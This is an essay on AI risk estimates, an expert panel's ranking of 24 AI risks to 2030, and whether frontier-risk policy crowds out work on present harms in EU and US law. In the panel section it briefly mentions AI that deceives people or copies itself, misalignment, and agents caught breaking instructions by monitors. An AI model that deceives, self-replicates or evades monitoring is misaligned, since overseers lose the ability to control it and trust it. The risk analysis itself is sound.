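The tournament figures and the panel's 21.5% could in principle both be right, because the tournament figures are for an event that kills 800 million people, while the panel's event could kill a million people or happen without any deaths.

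Christiano's estimate is harder to reconcile with the others, because a researcher who gives 5% with no deadline cannot also accept 50% within three years. Some of those researchers would probably give a higher figure today than in 2023, but the disagreement is too large to be only about definitions. Christiano also put the risk for the next year at about 10%. For both of his figures to hold, the risk would have to rise to about 25% in each of the following two years, which makes sense only if AI progress speeds up a great deal.

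The range in the table supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that such estimates are unreliable. It gives less support to their conclusion that governments should not base policy on these estimates, because a government that ignores them all is in practice treating the risk as small.

Estimates also depend heavily on the circumstances in which people give them. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed people at a Harvard event about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both before and after, the median estimate of existential risk, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70% in about an hour. Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised them.

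People who choose to attend such an event are not typical, and the expert group is tiny. But an hour's discussion can move such estimates by 20 percentage points, so they are not measurements. Surveys of people who volunteer because the subject worries them will also tend to produce high estimates.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have often been too cautious. According to Kestin and Soares, AI systems reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters predicted in 2021. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while METR's central estimate was about two times.

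Cautious forecasts have sometimes been right. Early predictions of human-level machines failed, and the researchers who answered Etzioni's 2016 survey were right not to expect superintelligence within ten years. Those who chose "more than 25 years" may prove too cautious, but it is too early to tell.

These were all forecasts of what AI would be able to do. Forecasts of AI catastrophes have no comparable track record, because too few of their deadlines have passed. Someone who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics has not necessarily underestimated the number of people AI will kill, which also depends on safeguards, who wants to cause harm and how quickly people respond.

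The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence. If the panel's 21.5% were spread evenly over five years, the risk would be about 4.7% a year, so even someone who believed that figure should have expected a first year without a catastrophe.

### How 272 experts ranked 24 risks

Most forecasts cover only extinction or takeover, so they can't be used to compare frontier harms with discrimination or unemployment. Saeri and colleagues had experts rate 24 kinds of AI risk on one five-point scale. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

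For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios covering the five years to September 2030. In "business as usual", governments and organisations keep their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

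The table gives the average chance of catastrophic harm for six of the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that can deceive people, develop weapons or copy itself, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the AI's own behaviour. "Competitive dynamics" means races between companies or states that lead them to release unsafe systems.

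In the mitigation scenario, where governments and companies take sensible precautions, the experts still put the chance of catastrophic harm at 11% for inequality and unemployment and 12% for environmental harm. The only other risks above 10% were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation. The one-point difference is too small to support a ranking, since the margins of error for the leading risks under business as usual were around five points or more either way. The experts thought inequality and unemployment were about as likely as dangerous capabilities to cause a catastrophe in this scenario.

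The experts expected precautions to reduce some risks more than others, with the largest falls, of about eight to ten points, for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, competitive dynamics and misalignment. One expert explained that inequality is "deeply entrenched in economic and social systems", so AI-specific measures may do little to reduce it. But Saeri and colleagues warn that a risk with a higher starting figure has more room to fall, so a larger drop does not prove that the risk is easier to reduce.

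The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual, and all 24 at least a 5% chance even with mitigation. These figures can't be combined as if the risks were independent, because many of the categories overlap. If AI helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, the same attack could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Treating 18 risks of 10% each as independent would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, which the panel did not predict.

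The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated AI users and the wider public as the most vulnerable to harm, and general-purpose AI developers and governments as the most responsible for addressing it. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors, and healthcare as highly vulnerable to loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. Most of the people who bear the harm are not the ones who can prevent it, and this applies equally to a benefits claimant and a possible victim of an AI-designed pathogen.

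When all the experts chose up to three risks that worried them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. Overreliance and unsafe use came eighth on this list but twentieth by severity, so the experts' worries did not simply follow their own estimates of harm.

### Who the experts were and what they were asked

The panel consisted of people who study AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. Some of the experts had put themselves forward, and each rated severity only for risks in their own field. People who spend years studying a danger probably chose it because they think it is serious.

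If specialists exaggerate the harms they study, every figure in the table could be too high. The order would stay the same only if specialists in each field exaggerate equally, and the answers provide no way to check this. The groups also differed in size, with 120 experts on dangerous capabilities, 66 on inequality and unemployment, and 34 on environmental harm.

Nearly four fifths of the experts came from Europe or North America. Only five of those who gave their region were from Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean, where the main worry may be missing out on AI. Most of the experts worked at universities or other research organisations. People who handle benefit claims or nurse patients might have noticed different harms, though they would have had less to say about misalignment.

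Saeri and colleagues kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short to avoid steering the answers, so one expert might have imagined a few voluntary tests and another a strict licensing system. The instructions also didn't make clear what to compare AI with. One expert gave the example of a statistical formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, which makes them less likely to get a transplant. The alternative may be an expensive blood test that their insurance doesn't cover. Whether the formula leads to more deaths depends on what those patients would really get instead.

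The answers are also over a year old. The panel finished before the Hugging Face break-in, METR's assessment and the cryptography findings, so its members might now give higher figures for dangerous capabilities.

A less obvious problem is that averaging the five levels treats each step up the scale as equal, even though the financial thresholds rise at least a hundredfold at each step from minor upwards. An expert who gives 5 points to negligible harm, 10 to minor, 35 to substantial, 30 to severe and 20 to catastrophic has an average severity of 3.5, close to the panel's 3.49 for dangerous capabilities. An expert who is certain of severe harm and one who expects substantial or catastrophic harm with equal probability both average 4. At the lower limit of each level, the first expects a loss of $100 million and the second about $50 billion.

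Documented harms can be rated on the same scale. Robodebt's A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts would rate as severe, one level below catastrophic, although the scheme involved no machine learning. A single wrongful refusal of care that caused a death would rate as substantial. Thousands of such refusals could together rate as severe, but only if someone identified them and counted them together.

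### A million deaths or 100 billion dollars

An event could count as catastrophic by passing the scale's thresholds for deaths or financial loss, or in eight other ways, such as making an authoritarian government impossible to remove. The experts did not say which criteria they had in mind. This matters a lot when comparing the agendas, because an AI-designed pathogen would mostly kill people, while mass unemployment would mostly cost them money.

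The $100 billion threshold is also low for what the scale calls "economic collapse", since it is less than 0.4% of annual US GDP. If a million workers earning $50,000 a year lost their jobs to AI and went two years without wages, they would lose $100 billion in total. That would be terrible for those workers, but few people would think it as bad as a million deaths.

To see how much the choice of threshold matters, suppose that new safeguards cut the chance of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points, roughly what the panel expected for dangerous capabilities. If the catastrophe just reaches the financial threshold, the expected saving is:

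10% × $100 billion = $10 billion

If it just reaches the threshold for deaths, the safeguards save:

10% × 1,000,000 lives = 100,000 lives

At $13 million a life, roughly the value the US Department of Transportation has used in recent years, those lives are worth $1.3 trillion. Both calculations use the same 10 points on the same scale, yet the second result is 130 times the first. Treating the thresholds as equal would value a life at $100,000. Even at $7 million a life, the lowest figure Shulman and Thornley considered, the lives would be worth 70 times the financial loss.

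A mix of the two kinds of catastrophe gives a value in between. If one catastrophe in ten would kill a million people and the other nine would each cost $100 billion, the 10-point reduction would be worth about $139 billion. If only one in a hundred were that deadly and the rest each cost $100 billion, it would be worth about $23 billion. The panel didn't give this proportion, so nobody can calculate the value of its 10-point reduction from the published percentages.

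The thresholds are also only minimums, so a disaster that kills five billion people counts the same as one that kills a million. They therefore don't distinguish the outcome that frontier advocates worry about most from smaller disasters. The same is true of economic harm. If unemployment caused by AI lowered American GDP by 1% for ten years, the loss would be about $2.8 trillion, 28 times the threshold.

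So the 11% and 12% figures do not show that unemployment and dangerous capabilities carry equal expected harm. The expected harm from dangerous capabilities could easily be larger, because there are more ways they could kill very large numbers of people. But that conclusion depends on an added assumption about deaths, not on the panel's ranking.

### Total losses and the next dollar

To divide its budget, a government needs to know how much spending would reduce each risk, as well as how much harm each risk could cause. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international risk management standard, which advises organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. That is a reasonable starting point when nobody knows what works, but it can waste money if extra spending barely reduces the largest risk.

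For example, suppose a $50 billion frontier safety programme achieves the whole 10-point reduction and saves an expected 100,000 lives, an average of 2,000 per billion dollars. The first $10 billion, spent on security and testing, achieves 9.9 of the 10 points, and the other $40 billion achieves the remaining 0.1. A government could instead fund hospital software testing, which saves 150 lives per billion.

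| Spending | Expected lives saved per billion dollars |
|---|---|
| First $10 billion on frontier safety | 9,900 |
| Next $40 billion on frontier safety | 25 |
| Testing hospital software | 150 |

These numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies to real budgets. The government should pay for the security and testing first, then the hospital software, then the rest of the frontier programme. If it had compared the total of 100,000 lives with the much smaller number that hospital testing could save, it would have spent the whole $50 billion on frontier safety first.

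The order could also be reversed. If companies had already paid for the security and testing, the government's next dollar would do more good in hospitals, even though frontier AI might still be the larger danger. If nobody had paid for them, a cautious official who thought the 9.9 points were exaggerated tenfold should still fund security and testing first, since they would save 990 expected lives per billion dollars.

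Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts what any measure would cost or how well it would work, and they acknowledge that their ranking reflects perceived danger rather than a comparison of costs and benefits.

Spending on present harms is easier to evaluate because governments can often test its effects directly. They could give better sepsis software to some hospitals and not others, then compare death rates. Researchers can't run such a trial on a catastrophe, but they can test some of the steps that would lead to one. For example, they can measure whether a safeguard stops a model from giving dangerous help, how often a monitor catches an agent breaking its instructions, and how long a hospital takes to replace weak encryption.

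## Whether one agenda takes attention, money or law from the other

Critics apply the distraction argument to attention and legislation as well as money. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said in October 2023 that playing down existing harms in favour of hypothetical ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". The argument needs to be tested separately for each of the three. People can become more worried about two dangers at once, but a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both. Passing one AI law might make the next one easier or harder to pass.

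There is little evidence that warnings about extinction make the public care less about present harms, and the evidence on money is too limited to show whether one agenda takes funding from the other. Critics who say the frontier agenda displaces work on present harms have a stronger argument about law. Several important rules on present harms have suffered setbacks since 2025 while frontier rules have spread, although most of that difference has other explanations.

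Even if investment in AI and worry about extinction have both grown, the worry need not have caused the investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which then draw effort away from current harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased investment and this led to more worry about extinction. It accepts that a warning could distract people somewhat if it is very abstract, concerns only future systems and explicitly plays down current harms.

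### What people worry about after reading about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested how news about AI affects public concern in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 9,300 were in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines and opening lines about existential risks from AI. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

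In the first study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the second, they rated how likely those harms were within ten years and how significant the impact would be. In the third, they rated all three. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
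| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly no |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

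The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

Only one result in the table, the fall of 0.42 in the second study, supports the distraction argument. It just missed the corrected standard, and the larger third study did not replicate it. The third study's figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of 0.2 is still possible but one of 0.42 is unlikely. Half of the second study's participants were British and all of the third's were American, so the headlines may have affected British readers differently.

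The question about impact is also hard to interpret. Participants rated the impact of existential risks, which could end humanity, about the same as that of immediate risks such as biased software. Many probably used the top of the scale for anything that sounded bad.

The paper's title claims slightly more than the experiments show. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people indifferent to job losses or bias, but they can't show what years of such headlines would do.

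Search data give some idea of the effect over a longer period. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms*, a late 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used Google searches from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected searches for 14 subjects, critics and organisations linked to AI ethics, after allowing for interest in AI generally. The period included spring 2023, when the pause letter and the statement on extinction put existential risk in the news.

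Ten of the 14 estimated effects could not be distinguished from zero. Searches for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League rose when interest in existential risk rose, while searches for copyright and "AI ethics" fell. The writer works in AI governance, is closer to the safety camp, and admits that the model leaves out other influences. The evidence is weak, but it does not suggest a general loss of interest in present harms.

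If the two agendas compete for public interest, present harms seem to have the advantage. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when messages describe nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships or mental health. It also concluded that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action. On this evidence, a group working on frontier risk that wants public support has a reason to talk about jobs too.

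### Why public concern is not the same as ministers' time

A survey respondent can rate both dangers as very serious, but a minister has limited time to deal with them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The paper also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

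A committee of Britain's House of Lords also said that apocalyptic concerns about AI were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee thought a catastrophe was possible but less likely than harms such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

Two events from late 2023 give conflicting evidence. President Biden's executive order on AI came months after extinction had become front-page news, yet it covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". At the Bletchley summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk and one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments could best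 deal with present harms. That division of work is reasonable only if those governments then act on those harms.

A more recent example of competition for time comes from the US Senate, where a present harm took priority. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, is negotiating a bill on catastrophic AI risk. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that he had scheduled a session to amend and vote on legislation before the August 2026 recess, but cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. This shows that committee time is scarce and that the frontier agenda doesn't always get it, though one cancelled session proves little about Congress as a whole.

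### Who pays for each agenda

The best published figures on whether one agenda took money from the other are old and cover only three organisations. The Effective Altruism Forum post listed grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of AI ethics, to the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded. The grants totalled $3.07 million in 2021 and $3.28 million in 2023.

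Some groups did noticeably better. In 2021, Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave $1.33 million over three years, an increase from about $114,000 a year to about $443,000. The second grant came after that spring's warnings about extinction, but foundations often spend months deciding on a grant, so the 2023 figures may reflect earlier priorities. Two donors and three recipients are also too few to represent a whole field.

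The larger sums are hard to compare:

| Source | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Ten American philanthropies | Present harms from AI | More than $200 million pledged in November 2023, with no deadline |
| British government | The taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute | £100 million in 2023 |
| Canadian and German governments | LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation | 300 million Canadian dollars |

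A pledge without a deadline could be spent over two years or twenty. The table also leaves out most spending on AI's immediate effects, because that money is in budgets that don't mention AI. Legal Aid of Arkansas paid for a lawsuit over home care, the Writers Guild negotiated limits on AI in an ordinary labour contract, and health services pay to test their own software. Almost all spending on frontier risk is labelled as such. Comparing only "AI risk" grants would therefore understate the funding for the immediate-effects agenda, though much of the money left out is for lawyers and negotiators rather than research.

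The distraction argument also holds only if donors would otherwise have paid for work on present harms from AI. That seems unlikely for Coefficient Giving, the largest private funder of AI safety. If its staff stopped believing in catastrophic AI risk, they would be more likely to fund pandemic prevention or effective altruism's older causes, such as malaria nets, than to fund work on biased hiring software. The people who lose out when it funds AI safety may therefore be children at risk of malaria, which is a serious harm but not the one AI ethics researchers usually describe.

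Similar reasoning applies to Ford and MacArthur, which support AI ethics as part of wider work on social justice. If they lost interest in AI, they would probably fund other work on discrimination and inequality rather than research on controlling superintelligent machines.

In government, the same ministry can pay for either agenda. Canada and Germany could have spent part of their LawZero money on trials of hospital software or on helping people appeal against benefits decisions. The size of the grants doesn't show whether either government would have done so.

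### Staff inside public bodies

Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government opened in November 2023, is a clear case of a public body narrowing its work. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. His department announced that it would concentrate on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

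The change supports part of the distraction argument, since the institute has a limited number of researchers and the government told them which problems to leave out. But the institute had always worked mainly on advanced models, and it was never responsible for enforcing discrimination law, which still applies to employers that use AI. Fraud and child abuse are also present harms, so the government seems to have sorted problems by whether they looked like security matters rather than whether they had already happened.

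The United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Dropping "safety" from the name suggests that fear of catastrophe was not driving these decisions.

The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, is short of staff. In July 2026 it had 145 people, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to the journalist Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that works on frontier risk, argued that the office should concentrate its limited resources on the few companies with the most capable models.

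If the office follows that advice, its staff will have less time for other duties, such as checking that companies tell people when they are talking to a machine. A larger budget could reduce this trade-off. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

### How the two kinds of law have fared

The main laws, compared, seem to support the distraction argument. Four of the six in the table mainly concern frontier models, and all four are in force or due to be by January 2027. The other two were the most ambitious attempts in Europe and the United States to regulate AI in consequential decisions. Legislators postponed one and replaced the other.

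| Law | Agenda | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Mainly frontier | They took effect in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026 |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Frontier | It took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier | Legislators narrowed it in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | Frontier | The governor signed it in July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027 |
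| EU duties on high-risk systems | Immediate effects | Lawmakers postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 or later |
| Colorado's AI Act | Immediate effects | Legislators replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026, before it took effect |

This pattern would count as distraction only if concern about frontier risk were one reason the other two laws were set back, and the record contains better explanations for both.

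### Why the EU postponed only its high-risk rules

The EU made the change through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act. The Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into other products from 2 August 2028.

Some people will wait longer for the Act's protections. The international law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market before December 2027 will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A company could start selling a program that ranks job applicants in November 2027 and avoid the new duties as long as it leaves the program largely unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unmodified,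 which gives a benefits office more than three years.

Industry lobbying is the most obvious explanation. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, according to Euronews' *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (2025). A Commission spokesman promised "no grace period" and "no pause" the next day, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. In November the Commission proposed the delay to the high-risk rules anyway. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) traces the Omnibus proposals to lobbying by large technology companies, with help from the Trump administration. Liberties, a civil liberties group, also blames the governments of Denmark and Germany.

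But lobbying can't explain the whole difference, because the 40 companies also asked for a pause on the general-purpose rules and didn't get it. Something else must have made the high-risk rules easier to delay.

Timing was one factor. The general-purpose duties were due to apply within a month of the letter, and companies were already following them by November, when the high-risk rules were still nine months away.

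Technical standards tell a company in detail how to meet a legal duty. The standards for the high-risk rules were not ready, which Orrick says helped drive the delay. Without them, a hospital supplier would have had to guess what counted as adequate testing. Makers of general-purpose models already had a code of practice, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed.

The standards may have been late because officials had put their effort into frontier models, as a defender of the distraction argument could argue. But European standards bodies were responsible for the standards, while the AI Office organised the code. The standards were also much harder to write, because the high-risk rules apply to software for hiring, credit, education, border control and much else, whereas a single code can cover a few companies that make similar products.

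Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay does not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. The duties for these models address weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or order it to withdraw a model, but it describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice, so the rules may change little even though they took effect on time.

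The Omnibus also strengthened some protections against present harms. From December 2026 it bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The requirement that chatbots identify themselves as AI took effect in August, as planned. If concern about frontier models had crowded out present harms, these rules would probably have been weakened or delayed too. Unlike the high-risk rules, they are simple to state and fairly cheap to follow.

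### What Colorado removed and what it kept

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 was the first comprehensive state law on AI. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination when they used AI in consequential decisions. Its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, passed the state Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, less than two weeks after its introduction.

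According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the new law still covers employment, housing, education, lending, insurance, healthcare and public benefits. A company must say when it uses an automated system to influence a decision in these areas. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the system played. The person can then ask to correct false data and have a human reconsider the decision.

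The new law has none of the duties meant to prevent the harm. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by a privacy group that supports state regulation, lists what the legislature removed:

- the duty of care to avoid discrimination
- risk management programmes
- impact assessments, in which a company examines a system's likely effects
- reports to the state's attorney general

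Many people never learn that they have grounds for a complaint. An applicant can challenge her own rejection, but she can't see that a program also rejects most other applicants from her neighbourhood. An impact assessment might have found that pattern before anyone applied. Enforcement is also weak, because only the attorney general can enforce the law and, until 2030, must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation.

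Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law because of pressure from industry and the federal government, not concern about human extinction. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami) describes sustained opposition from industry, which called the law unworkable and said it disproportionately burdened smaller companies. In December 2025, President Trump criticised the law by name in an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026, and the federal government moved to join the case.

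Trump objected that rules on algorithmic discrimination forced developers to take account of race and sex. The new law drops those rules, but the Colorado General Assembly notes that it sets out how developers and the companies using their systems share fault in lawsuits under existing discrimination law. Opponents attacked the old law for what it did, and they would have had the same reasons if nobody had worried about superintelligence. The bill's sponsors wanted to protect consumers without overburdening business, according to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

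### Why frontier laws were easier to pass

Frontier laws cover very few companies. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the Illinois law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. California and New York use the same thresholds. Small businesses that are exempt from these laws have no grounds to object to the cost of complying.

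If a frontier law cost five companies $5 million a year each, and a law on hiring software cost 20,000 employers $10,000 each, the frontier law would cost $25 million in total and the hiring law $200 million. Every legislator would also have constituents who had to pay for the hiring law.

Illinois's law passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, MeriTalk reports. It was the third state law of its kind, after California's and New York's, and the first to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Illinois legislators could borrow much of the text from those laws, including a definition of catastrophic risk almost identical to California's, while Colorado had no earlier state law to copy.

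Cost also weakened frontier laws. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a frontier bill that was stricter than Senate Bill 53, which he signed a year later. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it would "impose broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

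New York's legislature then amended the RAISE Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the legislature cut maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendment also limited the heavier duties to companies above the revenue threshold and delayed enforcement until January 2027. The RAISE Act and Colorado's law were therefore both weakened after complaints about the burden of compliance, which is hard to explain if the frontier agenda was gaining at the other's expense.

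Critics are right that a company can accept frontier safety rules while fighting rules on AI's immediate effects. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, then sued to stop Colorado's discrimination rules. A company may accept frontier rules because they require documents it already produces, and resist rules that could make it liable to thousands of rejected applicants. That would explain why frontier laws meet less resistance, but it does not mean they cause the other laws to fail. Large companies also do not all behave this way, since Meta signed no part of the code.

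### How a federal law could trade one agenda for the other

Congress could create a more direct conflict through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. So far, frontier laws have been at least as exposed to preemption as laws on present harms. In June 2026, a bipartisan House draft proposed a three-year override of state laws on developing AI models, but not of laws on using them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from one sponsor's office listed the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois among those that would become federal. Most of Colorado's law would probably have survived, because it governs the use of AI in decisions.

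The draft would have replaced the state frontier laws with similar federal duties, and it also included measures on AI's effects on workers. In July some of the same members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which focuses on what one of them called "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A bill on fewer subjects is easier to pass, but protections for workers then need their own bill and their own majority.

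Some groups focused on frontier risk also defended the states' other AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the June draft's focus on catastrophic risk, but opposed preemption partly because state laws did far more for child safety and consumer protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another AI safety group, ran advertisements against a ban on state AI laws. Its campaign fits the claim in the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that concern about one AI risk tends to support concern about others. Both groups also had frontier laws to protect, so they were not acting only for consumers.

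The Senate bill that Cruz is negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Majority Leader John Thune could test that alliance. Stan, citing Reuters, reports that the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of an unsafe model. It would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so the reach of the override was unclear.

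If the federal bill overrides only state laws on developing frontier models, Coloradans will keep their right to an explanation and a human review. If it also overrides laws on how companies use AI, they could lose both in exchange for a federal rule about catastrophes. Frontier advocates would then have to decide whether to accept a bill that gives them much of what they want but removes protections for people whom AI systems already affect.
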